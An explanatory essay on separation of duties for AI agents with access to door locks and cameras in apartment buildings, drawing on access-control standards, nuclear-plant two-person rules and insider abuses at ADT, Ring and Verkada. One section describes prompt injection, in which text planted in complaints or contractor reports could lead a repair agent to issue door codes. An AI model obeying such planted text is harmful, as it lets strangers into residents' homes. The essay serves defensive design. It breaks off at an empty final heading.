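# Separation of duties for AI agents with access to physical security systems

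## What separation of duties means, and what an agent in a building can do

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. Banks and armies practised it at vault doors and on paper forms long before anyone built it into software. In apartment buildings, AI agents (language models connected to tools, so that they can act as well as answer) now take residents' complaints, book repairs, issue door codes and view security cameras. Separating these duties requires deciding which permissions one agent may hold together and which steps need a second party. There is a long literature on this question for human staff, but much less is settled for agents.

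### One repair request

In an imaginary building, a resident of flat 4B reports a leaking kitchen tap. A clerk in the management office writes a work order, the property manager approves the cost, and the clerk books a plumber for Tuesday between ten and noon. The resident will be at work, so the clerk asks the security desk for a code that opens only the flat's door, and only during those two hours. Afterwards the plumber files a closing report and the resident tries the tap.

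| Step | Who proposes | Who approves | Who acts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Resident | Nobody; any resident may complain | Clerk logs it | Resident, from a copy |
| Work order | Clerk | Manager | Clerk sends it out | Bookkeeper, against the invoice |
| Technician | Clerk | Manager | Plumber takes the job | Resident, who gets the name beforehand |
| Door code | Clerk | Manager, with the resident's consent | Security desk issues it | Owner's auditor, from the door log |
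| Closing report | Plumber | Manager | Clerk closes the order | Resident, by trying the tap |

The work on one tap involves seven parties, though small offices merge several of them. An agent with accounts in the right systems can replace the clerk, the manager and the security desk at once, and products that automate much of the sequence are already on the market. Most of the risk is in the fourth row, because whoever can both request and issue a door code can let anybody into 4B with paperwork that looks in order. If the same party also closes the work order, nobody independent can confirm the record, because the resident was out.

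Security engineers call a person or program a principal if it can hold permissions and have actions attributed to it. The code is an entry credential, like a key, a card or a phone token. An insider is a principal that uses legitimately granted access to do harm. Separation of duties is mainly a defence against insiders, though it also catches honest mistakes.

Separation of duties is easy to confuse with two related ideas, least privilege and the two-person rule. Least privilege means giving each party only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A plumber who needs one door for two hours would be over-privileged with a code that opened every flat or still worked months later. The two-person rule is a form of separation of duties in which two authorised people must take part in, or agree to, the same act, as when two bank officials each know half of a vault combination.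 It differs from ordinary separation, which assigns successive steps to different people.

Least privilege alone does not solve the problem of the fourth row, because it limits an agent only to the permissions its task requires. An agent assigned to "handle repairs from start to finish" needs every permission in the table, so none of them counts as excessive. Only a rule restricting which permissions one agent may hold together would prevent this.

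The two-person rule has limits. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, opens with two robberies that defeated it. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an employee helped the robbers from inside, and they forced the two guards who held the vault's keys and combinations to open it. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, the gang took relatives of two officials hostage and left with £26.5 million. Two-person control is still useful because a thief must corrupt or coerce two people instead of one, but it doesn't guarantee security. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, traces through the early literature a 1973 remark by the computer scientist Roger Needham about this benefit: with two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient", and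 of these three, deception matters most for agents.

### The static and the dynamic form

In the static form, no one may hold two conflicting roles at all. Its standard statement belongs to role-based access control, a scheme in which permissions attach to job roles and people acquire permissions by receiving roles. The American National Standards Institute adopted a standard for such systems, and the draft, ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2003), includes static separation as an optional component. An administrator names a set R of conflicting roles and a number n of at least 2. The constraint is that no user may be assigned n or more roles from R. In symbols, for every user u,

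|roles(u) ∩ R| < n.

For the repair, let R contain four roles: order writer, approver, code issuer and reviewer. With n = 2, each role must go to a different principal, and the software blocks any attempt to make the order-writing agent a code issuer as well. With n = 3, the agent may write orders and issue codes, but it may not also approve or review. If R has m roles and nobody may hold n of them, covering all m takes at least m/(n − 1) principals, rounded up, which is four when n = 2 and two when n = 3. With n = 3, one agent can still both request codes and issue them, so the rule protects 4B only if the software will not issue a code until the approver has signed.

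A rule that stops one user from holding certain roles together can be in force and still fail to separate duties. Li and his co-authors distinguish the policy, which is that no single user can complete the task, from the role-exclusion rule meant to enforce it. If an administrator puts every permission into one role, perhaps called "building agent", the agent holds a single role and breaks no rule. The rule can also fail when permissions change over time. In their example, Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with the power to authorise payments, and Bob can pay for his own order although he never held both permissions at once. Li and his co-authors also proved that checking whether a set of exclusion rules enforces a given policy is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This hardly matters for a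 building with five roles. A large landlord with hundreds would need software to do the checking, and the researchers point to existing algorithms that work well in practice.

The dynamic form is less strict because it lets a principal hold both roles, as long as the principal does not use both on the same task. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, showed how to enforce it with a cheque voucher. A clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque, and all three must be different people. The voucher records who performed each step, so once Tom has prepared it and Dick has approved it, the system rejects Tom's attempt to issue the cheque and accepts Harry's. Tom can still issue cheques on vouchers that other clerks prepared. Dick may fill in as a clerk, but he cannot approve a voucher he prepared. A work order could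 carry the same three signatures. Each order would still need three people, as it would if the static form separated the three roles, but either of two clerks could write the order or issue the code, as long as the same clerk did not do both.

Sandhu also distinguished short-lived records, such as vouchers, from lasting ones, such as accounts, and proposed that nobody change a lasting record directly. An account would change only as a side effect of a completed voucher. This rule suits buildings well, where the lasting record is the list of who may open which door. No one, human or agent, would edit that list directly, and a code for 4B would be added only when a work order with the required signatures reached the step that issues it.

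ANSI's standard uses "dynamic" for a weaker rule, which bans activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues argue that this rule serves least privilege and is not suitable for enforcing separation of duties. A clerk can write an order, log out, then log back in and approve it without breaking the rule. An agent could do the same by opening a new session for each step.

ANSI's standard notes that the concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents", but limits it to human beings for simplicity. Sandhu argued that duties should stay separate even when programs make the decisions. Some of his contemporaries thought one program could then prepare, approve and issue, but he wanted three separate programs, with no single programmer able to modify all of them. By that test, three agents that take their instructions from one employee count as one party. The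 same concern seems to apply to three agents built on the same model, since whatever misleads one may well mislead the others, but this is an inference, because Sandhu was writing about ordinary code.

### Clark and Wilson, and the NIST controls

Much of this work goes back to a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, who compared military and commercial security. Military policy concentrated on keeping secrets, but they argued that businesses care more that their records are correct and that nobody can falsify them. Their two main mechanisms for this were well-formed transactions, which let users change data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent with one another, and separation of duties, which keeps the records consistent with the outside world.

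The second claim rests on the fact that a computer ordinarily cannot detect whether goods have arrived, so a firm splits the operation among people and relies on their separate reports agreeing. The four steps in Clark and Wilson's purchasing example are ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming delivery, and authorising payment. In Li and colleagues' analysis, requiring a different person for each step may be too strict. It could be enough that three people take part and that the person who orders the goods does not authorise payment. The same reasoning applies to repairs, where a closing report that reads "tap replaced" is unconfirmed until someone other than its writer has looked. Cameras can give the building's computer some evidence of the work, but footage that the same agent selects and interprets adds little independence.

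Security staff in the United States usually meet these ideas through a government catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separating, and then to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST adds that the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept where the party recorded cannot alter it. An agent that could both issue door codes and edit the door log would defeat the log's purpose. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. This is a normal risk in a building, where the work orders, locks and cameras often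 come from three vendors, and one agent can hold an account in all three products even if each is properly configured.

Control AC-3(2), dual authorization, is the two-person rule. The organisation chooses which commands it covers, and the system must refuse to execute them until two authorised individuals approve. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. The control doesn't specify whether issuing a door code needs two approvals, though nuclear plants have a rule that two alarm-station operators must agree before anyone disables a lock. It is also unclear whether an agent could be one of the two approvers. The least-privilege control, AC-6, covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which closely matches an agent, but AC-5 and AC-3(2) refer to individuals.

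### Doors, and the right to leave

A physical access control system consists of the readers, locks, controllers and software that control who may open which door and when. Somebody presents a card or phone, or types a code. The reader passes the number to a controller, a small computer that checks it against a list of numbers, doors and hours. If it matches, the controller releases the lock for a few seconds and records the event. The list comes from management software, which also holds the permissions that matter for separation of duties. One account may only be able to read the door log, while others can issue credentials, change the permitted hours, release a lock remotely or create further accounts. A smart lock on a flat door combines reader, controller and lock in one unit and often gets its codes from the maker's online service, but the permissions are much the same. A rule about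 entry has to cover both issuing codes and unlocking remotely, because either one lets a person in, even though they appear as separate functions in the software.

Fire codes generally require that people inside can open an exit door immediately, without a key, a code or anyone's approval. On many doors, the inside handle retracts the latch mechanically, even when the software keeps the door locked from the outside. Where a magnet holds an exit shut, codes usually require it to release when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. Prisons and some hospital wards have special provisions, but apartment buildings do not. In an apartment building, a two-person rule can therefore govern who may enter or disable a lock, but not whether someone may leave.

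Emergencies also complicate entry because a firefighter or paramedic cannot wait for a second person's approval. NIST tells organisations to weigh that risk before they adopt dual authorization where safety may require an immediate response. A separate control, AC-3(10), provides for a logged override when human life is threatened, limited to defined roles and conditions.

### Cameras

Security cameras send video to a recorder in the building or to the maker's servers. Software shows the video live, stores it for a set number of days and lets users search it. Some systems also flag people, number plates or faces. Watching live, replaying, exporting, deleting and adding another viewer can each be a separate permission. Adding a viewer deserves the most care because it gives someone else access to the video.

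Misuse of a camera is harder to notice than misuse of a door code. An intruder may leave signs in the flat, but someone watching a hallway through a camera leaves none there, so the viewing log may be the only evidence. Camera access also makes permission to issue door codes easier to abuse, because a principal with both can see when residents go out and let someone in while they are away.

### How an agent acts, and how text can turn it

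*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The user states a task in plain language. The model requests a tool, such as "create work order", and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then reads the result and chooses the next step. Because the model can act only through the tools the operator has connected and the accounts behind them, the operator can use those tools and accounts to enforce a separation of duties that does not depend on the model's judgement.

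That enforcement matters because the model's behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99 per cent of improper requests still leaves one per cent for an attacker to exploit. They favour fixed checks outside the model, along with human approval for sensitive actions. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary app, because an app's developer can list its permissions in advance, while an agent's needs become known only when the task arrives. An agent told to comment on one entry in a programmers' issue tracker should be able to reach that entry and write in the comment box, but have access to nothing else. If it is then asked to summarise the entry, it needs different permissions. A repair agent's needs likewise change with every complaint, so it is tempting to give it a standing account that covers every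 door.

Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. It works because instructions and information reach the model in the same form. Models can't ignore every instruction they read, since much of their usefulness depends on following some of them. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and a work order may properly direct it to another work order. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a legitimate change of plan from an attack by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, and they find that current agents have no dependable way to establish the source. They compare the situation to a web page that loads code from strangers, except that browsers confine such code behind firm barriers, while agents have, at best, barriers that usually hold. A repair agent reads complaints, emails and contractors'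 reports every day, nearly all written by people who have no authority to open a door. If the agent can issue door codes without anyone else's agreement, any of these people could get one by deceiving it once.

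## Nuclear plants: two operators must agree before a lock is disabled

Nuclear power plants in the United States face the same weakness in their human staff. An operator at a security console can switch off a sensor or release an electronic lock, so one who has been bribed, threatened or fooled could clear a path towards the reactor. To prevent this, the federal rule *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.55) requires two operators in separate rooms to agree before either can disable a lock on the way in.

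### Two alarm stations

A plant under this rule has a protected area surrounded by fences and walls. Inside it are vital areas, which hold the equipment that keeps the reactor and its fuel safe. A person must normally pass at least two physical barriers to reach that equipment. Vital areas include the reactor control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station.

Alarms and camera images appear in two alarm stations at the same time. Each station needs at least one trained operator on duty around the clock, and the plant may not give that operator other work that would interfere. No single act within the range of attacks that plants must plan for may disable both stations. At least one must still be able to assess alarms, direct the response and call for outside help. Newer plants must build both stations to the same standard, so that either one can do the whole job.

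Paragraph (i)(4)(ii)(F) contains the two-person rule. At the entrances to protected and vital areas, an operator must not be able to change the status of a detection point (for example, by telling the system to ignore a door sensor) or deactivate a lock or other access control device without the "knowledge and concurrence" of the operator in the other station. Sending the other operator a message is not enough, because that operator must also agree. The paragraph uses "cannot" rather than "may not" for acting alone, which suggests a technical block and not just an instruction, although plants can choose the mechanism.

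The concurrence clause applies only to acts that weaken a barrier for everybody, so issuing a badge doesn't need the second station's agreement. Plants instead control badges and keys by giving keys only to people whose work requires them, keeping a list of holders, accounting for every key at least once a year, and changing or disabling access when someone leaves on bad terms. In an apartment building, the nearest equivalents to the acts the clause covers would be switching off a camera or leaving the street door unlocked, while issuing a two-hour code for flat 4B is closer to issuing a badge.

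Operators in both stations must also know how each alarm was resolved, and the plant must keep a record of every alarm, its cause and its resolution. If an operator dismisses an alarm, a colleague will therefore know about it and others can check the record later. People independent of those who run the security programme must review the programme at least every 24 months, which is similar to NIST's advice to assign access control and audit to different people.

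### Plutonium fuel, threats and emergencies

The rule is stricter for mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium and so might attract a thief. The plant keeps fresh assemblies of this fuel in the spent fuel pool and must lock or disable the equipment that moves them when no move is authorised. The security shift supervisor and the operations shift manager, who belong to different departments, must both approve removing the locks. Whenever anyone needs access to the controls or the handling equipment, two people must be present and able to see each other. An armed officer who knows which activities are authorised must also watch the move. This is the most complete separation of duties in the rule, because different people approve, carry out and observe the move. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), which licenses American reactors, notes in a proposal to delete these provisions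 that they have never applied to any plant.

After a credible threat to the site, plants must also ensure that anyone in a vital area stays within another person's line of sight. At other times an authorised worker may enter alone, but disabling a lock always requires a second person.

In an emergency, a plant may suspend any of these measures if this is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the plant's licence is immediately apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator, who is qualified to direct the running of the reactor, must approve the suspension, though some newer plants may use a "generally licensed" reactor operator instead. A plant may also suspend measures during severe weather to protect the guards, in which case the operator also takes advice from the security supervisor or manager. The plant must report and document the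 suspension and restore the measures as soon as conditions permit. One person can therefore suspend the two-person rule, but that person comes from reactor operations, not the alarm stations.

### How missile crews enforce the rule

Launch crews for the US Air Force's Minuteman missiles work under a two-person rule that the equipment enforces. When an order arrives, both officers compare its code with a sealed card from a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also holds one of two launch keys, which they must turn at the same moment in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second launch centre must also verify the order and turn its own keys, so a launch takes four people and four keys. On submarines, some of the keys are in safes whose combinations nobody on board knows until the launch order supplies them.

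At a power plant, the second operator's agreement may pass through a computer or a telephone, so its strength depends on how well the plant has built and maintained that link, whereas a missile officer cannot act alone because the two key slots are too far apart for one person. The Air Force also requires both people to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other, so a bystander who merely turns a key on request does not count. European law likewise requires two competent people where a camera system identifies someone.

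Even so, the crews check only that an order is authentic. The president can order a launch alone, and the two-person rule applies only after that decision. When Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, the Air Force discharged him. Similarly, an approver in an apartment building could confirm that a work order is genuine without discovering that the complaint behind it was invented to get someone into a flat.

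### An open valve at Doel

On 5 August 2014 the Doel 4 reactor in northern Belgium shut down after its steam turbine lost its lubricating oil. Somebody had opened a valve by hand. The valve was meant to drain the oil quickly into an emergency tank in case of fire, and nobody had ordered it opened, according to The Brussels Times' *The seven-year-long investigation into an attempted sabotage of the Doel* (2021). VRT NWS put the loss at 65,000 litres in 37 minutes in *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine, which was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, ran dry and its shaft seized, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF.

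The evidence suggests that an insider was responsible but does not prove it. Nuclear Engineering International quoted the Belgian nuclear regulator's conclusion that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention". World Nuclear News reported in *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) that the valve was undamaged and that the regulator thought a worker had probably acted deliberately. Electrabel, the plant's operator, ruled out an intruder but would not discuss whether an employee was responsible, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). Federal prosecutors took over the case because of a possible terrorist motive, and in early 2016 they were also still considering revenge. After seven years, investigators had not established who opened the valve. The Brussels Times reported that there was no camera near it.

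VRT NWS estimated the repairs at 30 million euros. The lost electricity probably cost far more, since Power Engineering reported that Electrabel could lose 40 million euros a month in net recurring income. The company first expected the reactor to stay offline until at least the end of the year, as World Nuclear News reported in *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*, but later announced a restart for 21 December. A restart then would mean an outage of 138 days, or about 180 million euros in lost income at the monthly figure.

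The regulator's response covered every Belgian nuclear power station, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. It required many more cameras, a modified badge system, and additional checks on back-up circuits and the configuration of database backups. It also introduced a "four eyes" rule, which allows employees to enter certain areas only in pairs. The valve drains oil during a fire, so it has to remain easy to open, and a second lock could make a fire worse. Requiring pairs in the room keeps the valve usable, but a saboteur would need either a partner or a distracted colleague.

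The American concurrence clause would not have prevented the damage at Doel. It covers sensors and locks at entrances, but the valve was a piece of machinery that somebody with permission to be there could probably reach.

### Rules that existed on paper

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites, armies, banks and bodyguard units. It reports that insiders committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

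Several of the lessons are about managers who wrongly assume that their own staff are loyal, that background checks have removed the risk, and that somebody will act on a warning sign. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. Sharif Mobley, later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He spoke to fellow union members about holy war, and apparently none of them reported it, though the rules required them to. Bunn and Sagan also warn managers to look for motives other than malice. The scientist who probably mailed anthrax to American politicians and reporters in 2001, killing five people, seems to have wanted attention and funding for his field.

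Bunn and Sagan also advise against relying on any single measure, citing a test in which all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal could be defeated without inspectors noticing. They warn that insiders learn how the security works. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's database for his name to see whether he was under investigation. Another lesson is to prepare for failure as well as try to prevent it. The accident plan at Fukushima in Japan had described a severe accident as practically unthinkable, and the operators had prepared little for one.

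The eighth lesson, not to assume that people follow security rules, bears most directly on a two-person rule. American and Russian guards have slept on duty, patrolled without ammunition, and turned off detection systems because they were tired of false alarms. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, the way to a vault of weapons-grade material had two radiation monitors, one after the other. Every Thursday the staff switched off the more sensitive one because work in the building next door kept triggering it. At another Russian site, American auditors photographed a security door that staff had propped open on the day of the visit.

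Two of the worst security failures happened at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four layers of fencing and set off several detectors. Nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for construction work, though it was before dawn. Years earlier, the contractor that guarded Y-12 had been cheating on its security exercises. Its managers told the guards in advance what the mock attackers would do, and the force received top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses.

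Bunn and Sagan say that nuclear plants do not routinely break their rules. They attribute the violations that do occur to incentives. Staff bend a rule when it conflicts with a deadline or with getting on with colleagues, and they lose respect for rules that look pointless. Bunn and Sagan therefore advise plants to remove needless rules, test the useful ones, and make the tests realistic. If a landlord required two approvals for every minor repair, staff would probably lose respect for that rule too.

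### Collusion, habit and cost

A two-person rule does not stop two people who agree to break it. About 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite involved several insiders. In 1998 a group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Coercion can also defeat a pair who never conspired, as it did in the Belfast bank robbery.

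Defenders of the two-person rule can answer that if 10 per cent of the crimes were conspiracies, most of the rest were committed by people acting alone, whom the rule obstructs. An insider who needs a partner has to approach a colleague, who may report it. This is a good argument, but the figure does not fully support it, because some of those lone insiders might have recruited help if they had needed it. Bunn and Sagan recommend adding layers of security, so that even a small group has more to overcome, and having a team look for ways such a group might succeed.

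How much a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each would accept one bad request in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both accept one in 10,000. If the mistakes have a correlation ρ, the chance p that one person errs gives a chance for both of

p² + ρp(1 − p),

which, for p = 0.01 and a modest ρ of 0.1, is about one in 900. A common supervisor can produce such a correlation, as can one convincing phone call to both rooms, or a shared model when the approvers are AI systems.

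A second checker can also make the first less careful. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, two offices of an FBI-run task force knew that he had been writing to a foreign terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was. Unlike the arrangement at Fort Hood, the concurrence clause offers some protection against this, because the lock stays active until the second operator acts.

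Habit is harder to defend against, because an operator who has agreed to a thousand legitimate requests may agree to the next without looking. Guards at Y-12 got used to ignoring alarms, and operators probably become careless about approvals in the same way, though this is an inference. The best defence is to keep the requests few and the approvers competent. The nuclear rule requires agreement only when someone wants to disable a sensor or a lock, and the Air Force's standard excludes a partner who could not recognise a wrong step.

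The remaining objection is cost. Staffing one post all week takes 168 hours, or just over four people working 40 hours each, before leave and training. The second alarm station doubles that. Few landlords could afford it, but they may not need a dedicated second person, since a plumber's door code for Tuesday can wait until somebody in the office has time to review it. Rules adopted in a hurry may not last. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and deliberately crashed the aircraft in 2015, many authorities and airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, but the German airlines had dropped the procedure by 2017.

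In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed rewriting section 73.55 as part of a package that it expects to save between 561 million and 1.01 billion dollars over 30 years. The commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* describes the change as replacing decades-old prescriptions with performance standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists responded in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes are meant to save owners money and would make plants more vulnerable to attack.

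The draft drops the minimum of ten armed responders, the requirement that two guards search each vehicle, and the clause on recording every alarm from the alarm-station paragraph. But it keeps both continuously staffed stations and, almost word for word, the concurrence clause. The agency was looking for savings, so its decision to keep them is fairly strong evidence that it considers them worth the wages. However, the draft would exempt a plant from most of the section, including the two stations, if the plant could show that no attack within the planning assumptions would cause a serious release, even with no guards or operators responding.

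The proposal was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order. Security inspections are changing sooner. In April the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved an inspection plan that uses about half the previous resources and looks at a plant's overall performance instead of separate requirements. The agency says the goals are unchanged, but inspectors may have fewer chances under the plan to notice that an operator has begun agreeing to everything.

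## Camera companies: technicians and employees who watched customers

Employees at three American security companies could view cameras in customers' homes or on hospital wards without anyone else's agreement, whereas an operator at a nuclear plant needs a colleague's agreement to disable a lock. All three companies had rules or training against misuse, but their software allowed it. Some employees needed access to some cameras for repairs or support calls, but each company gave them access to far more cameras than that work required.

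### ADT: a technician who could add himself as a viewer

ADT installs alarms and cameras in homes. Customers watch their cameras through an online account, ADT Pulse, which lists the people who may log in. Telesforo Aviles, a technician in the Dallas area, added his own email address to customers' lists during service visits, which gave him live video from inside their homes. *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, 2021) reports that he admitted entering roughly 200 accounts more than 9,600 times over four and a half years. He noted which homes had attractive women and watched the women for sexual gratification.

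Aviles pleaded guilty to computer fraud in January 2021 and faced up to five years in prison, the same office announced in *ADT Technician Pleads Guilty to Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021). In June, a judge sentenced him to 52 months.

According to ADT (2020), a customer called about an unauthorised email address on an account, and the company then investigated and found that Aviles had added his address to other customers' accounts too. ADT counted 220 affected customers, slightly more than the prosecutors' round figure. In April 2020 it fired Aviles and reported him to the police. The same address on the user lists of 220 unrelated households should be easy to find, so it seems that nobody at ADT had looked.

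Aviles's job was to service the equipment, but he could also add people who were allowed to watch through it. ADT says that he misused a function in the system's service mode, and that adding himself was "neither necessary nor permitted". Least privilege would therefore have stopped him, since a technician's account could have lacked the function altogether. But customers sometimes need to add a viewer, for example when a partner moves in. With separate duties, the technician would keep the camera working and the account holder would decide who can watch.

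One weakness of customer approval is that few householders can judge whether a technician needs the access he asks for. Aviles told some customers that he needed to add himself temporarily to "test" the system. Most householders would not meet the Air Force's requirement that the second person understand the task. Permission that expired at the end of the visit would have limited the damage even when the customer believed him.

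ADT said afterwards that it was modifying the platform to prevent this kind of enrolment. Its other changes were meant to detect it. Customers now get an automatic email when anyone adds a user, and a list of authorised users at the end of each visit and every quarter. ADT also began automated checks for abnormal account activity, with staff to investigate what the checks flag. The emails and lists go to the right person, because the householder knows better than anyone at ADT who belongs on the account, but they only help if the householder reads them.

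An AI agent that arranges camera repairs in an apartment building is in much the same position as the technician. It may need to know whether a camera is working, but it does not need the power to add viewers.

### Ring: every employee could watch every customer

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells video doorbells and indoor cameras. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Ring in May 2023, and Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that before September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos. Until July 2017 they could also download and share them freely. According to the complaint, a support agent helping one customer could open the videos of thousands of others, and an engineer working on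 an outdoor floodlight camera could watch people in their bedrooms.

Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, some of them his colleagues. He looked for cameras whose names suggested a bedroom or bathroom, and often watched for an hour or more a day. A female colleague noticed this in August and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed the report on only after noticing that all the videos the man watched were of "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and dismissed him.

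The supervisor's first answer shows how broad access can hide misuse. If engineers routinely open many customers' videos, an engineer who does so for his own pleasure doesn't stand out. Narrower access would have made it harder for him to watch the videos and easier for others to notice if he did.

Ring narrowed access in stages. From September 2017, support agents needed the customer's consent to view a video, but engineers and the Ukrainian contractors did not. In January 2018, another male employee watched a female colleague's stored recordings. The next month Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to view, and a year later it required the customer's consent for most staff. According to the FTC, one employee during this period gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband. The FTC also describes an employee who gave Ring devices to many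 people and secretly watched their videos until he left the company in September 2019. Ring learned of the secret viewing only when a whistleblower came forward in August 2020.

Ring had given support and engineering staff unrestricted access to customers' videos. The consent rule separates their work from that access by making the customer the second party, so the agent can ask to see a video but the customer decides. A rule based on business need is weaker if the engineer who wants to look also decides whether the need exists.

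Consent also depends on the security of the customer's account, because someone who has taken over the account could presumably give consent in the customer's name. The FTC alleges that outsiders broke into the accounts of more than 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020, and that fewer than 2 per cent of customers used Ring's optional two-step login in 2019.

According to the FTC, Ring cannot say how many employees misused their access because it had no basic measures to monitor viewing before February 2019. It learned of the known incidents from employees who chose to report them, although it had neither trained them in security nor required them to report. The FTC thinks it "highly likely" that many other incidents went unnoticed. The agency was arguing its own case, but the inference is reasonable because discovery depended so heavily on chance.

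### Verkada: one support account and 150,000 cameras

Verkada sells cameras and door-access systems to businesses, which manage them through its web platform, Command. Its own staff misused its cameras before an outsider did. Vice (2020) reported that in August 2019 a sales director posted office-camera pictures of women colleagues, found with Verkada's face search, in a company chat channel where staff made sexual jokes about them. The research firm IPVM, which broke the story, explained that ordinary employees had access to the office cameras so that they could demonstrate the product to potential customers. A few cameras in a showroom would have been enough for that. Verkada at first fired nobody, a decision its chief executive defended, according to Newser's *Staff Used $1B Startup's Security Cameras to Harass* (2020). It later dismissed three employees, according to the security company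 ThreatDown's *150,000 Verkada security cameras hacked*.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), filed after a referral from the FTC, describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in a Verkada customer support server in March 2021 and gained a support account with "Super Admin" privileges. The account gave the intruder access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, children at play and prisoners in their cells, and kept some cameras open for more than 90 minutes. Verkada learned of the intrusion only when a news outlet that the intruder had contacted asked it for comment.

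The intruder could reach 150,000 cameras, but the Justice Department puts the number actually accessed in the thousands. Verkada's *Summary* of the incident refers to 97 affected organisations and reports no evidence that anyone altered or deleted stored video.

Many of Verkada's own employees may have had the same access. Three former employees told Bloomberg that more than 100 people could look through customers' cameras (The Star, *Verkada workers had extensive access to private customer cameras*, 2021). Two of them said that this included sales staff and interns (The Japan Times, 2021). Verkada replied that it had limited this access to engineers and support staff (*Verkada allowed at least 100 employees*, 2021). The former employees were anonymous, and the Justice Department did not include their claim in its complaint. The complaint did allege that Verkada had failed to apply least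 privilege, which is consistent with their account but does not confirm the number.

Verkada's system asked staff to enter a reason before they viewed a customer's camera. A former employee said "Nobody cared about checking the logs" and that typing a single space was enough, according to HotHardware's *Verkada Employees Had Direct Access To Thousands Of Private Camera Feeds*. Super Admins could also reveal a feed that the customer had set to private, htxt reports. If these accounts are right, one person could override the customer's privacy setting, watch the video and write the only justification for doing so.

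Verkada had received warnings before the camera breach. In December 2020 an intruder misused one of its servers for more than two weeks before Amazon, which hosted the server, alerted the company. Verkada's logs were so inadequate that the forensic firm that investigated could not determine whether the intruder had taken any data. The firm recommended better alerts and an end to shared accounts. When several people share an account, the log shows which account opened a camera but not which person used it. In February 2021, weeks before the camera breach, a consulting firm reported serious gaps in administrative privileges and monitoring.

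If support accounts had opened only the cameras of customers who had asked for help, and only until the problem was solved, support would have been separate from general viewing. The intruder would also have gained little access, because an outsider who takes over an insider's account gets only that insider's permissions. Likewise, an attacker who manipulates an AI agent with planted text gets only the agent's permissions. Genea, a competitor, reports that Verkada's chief executive confirmed the company had revoked its staff's global access to cameras after the criticism.

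### What the courts ordered

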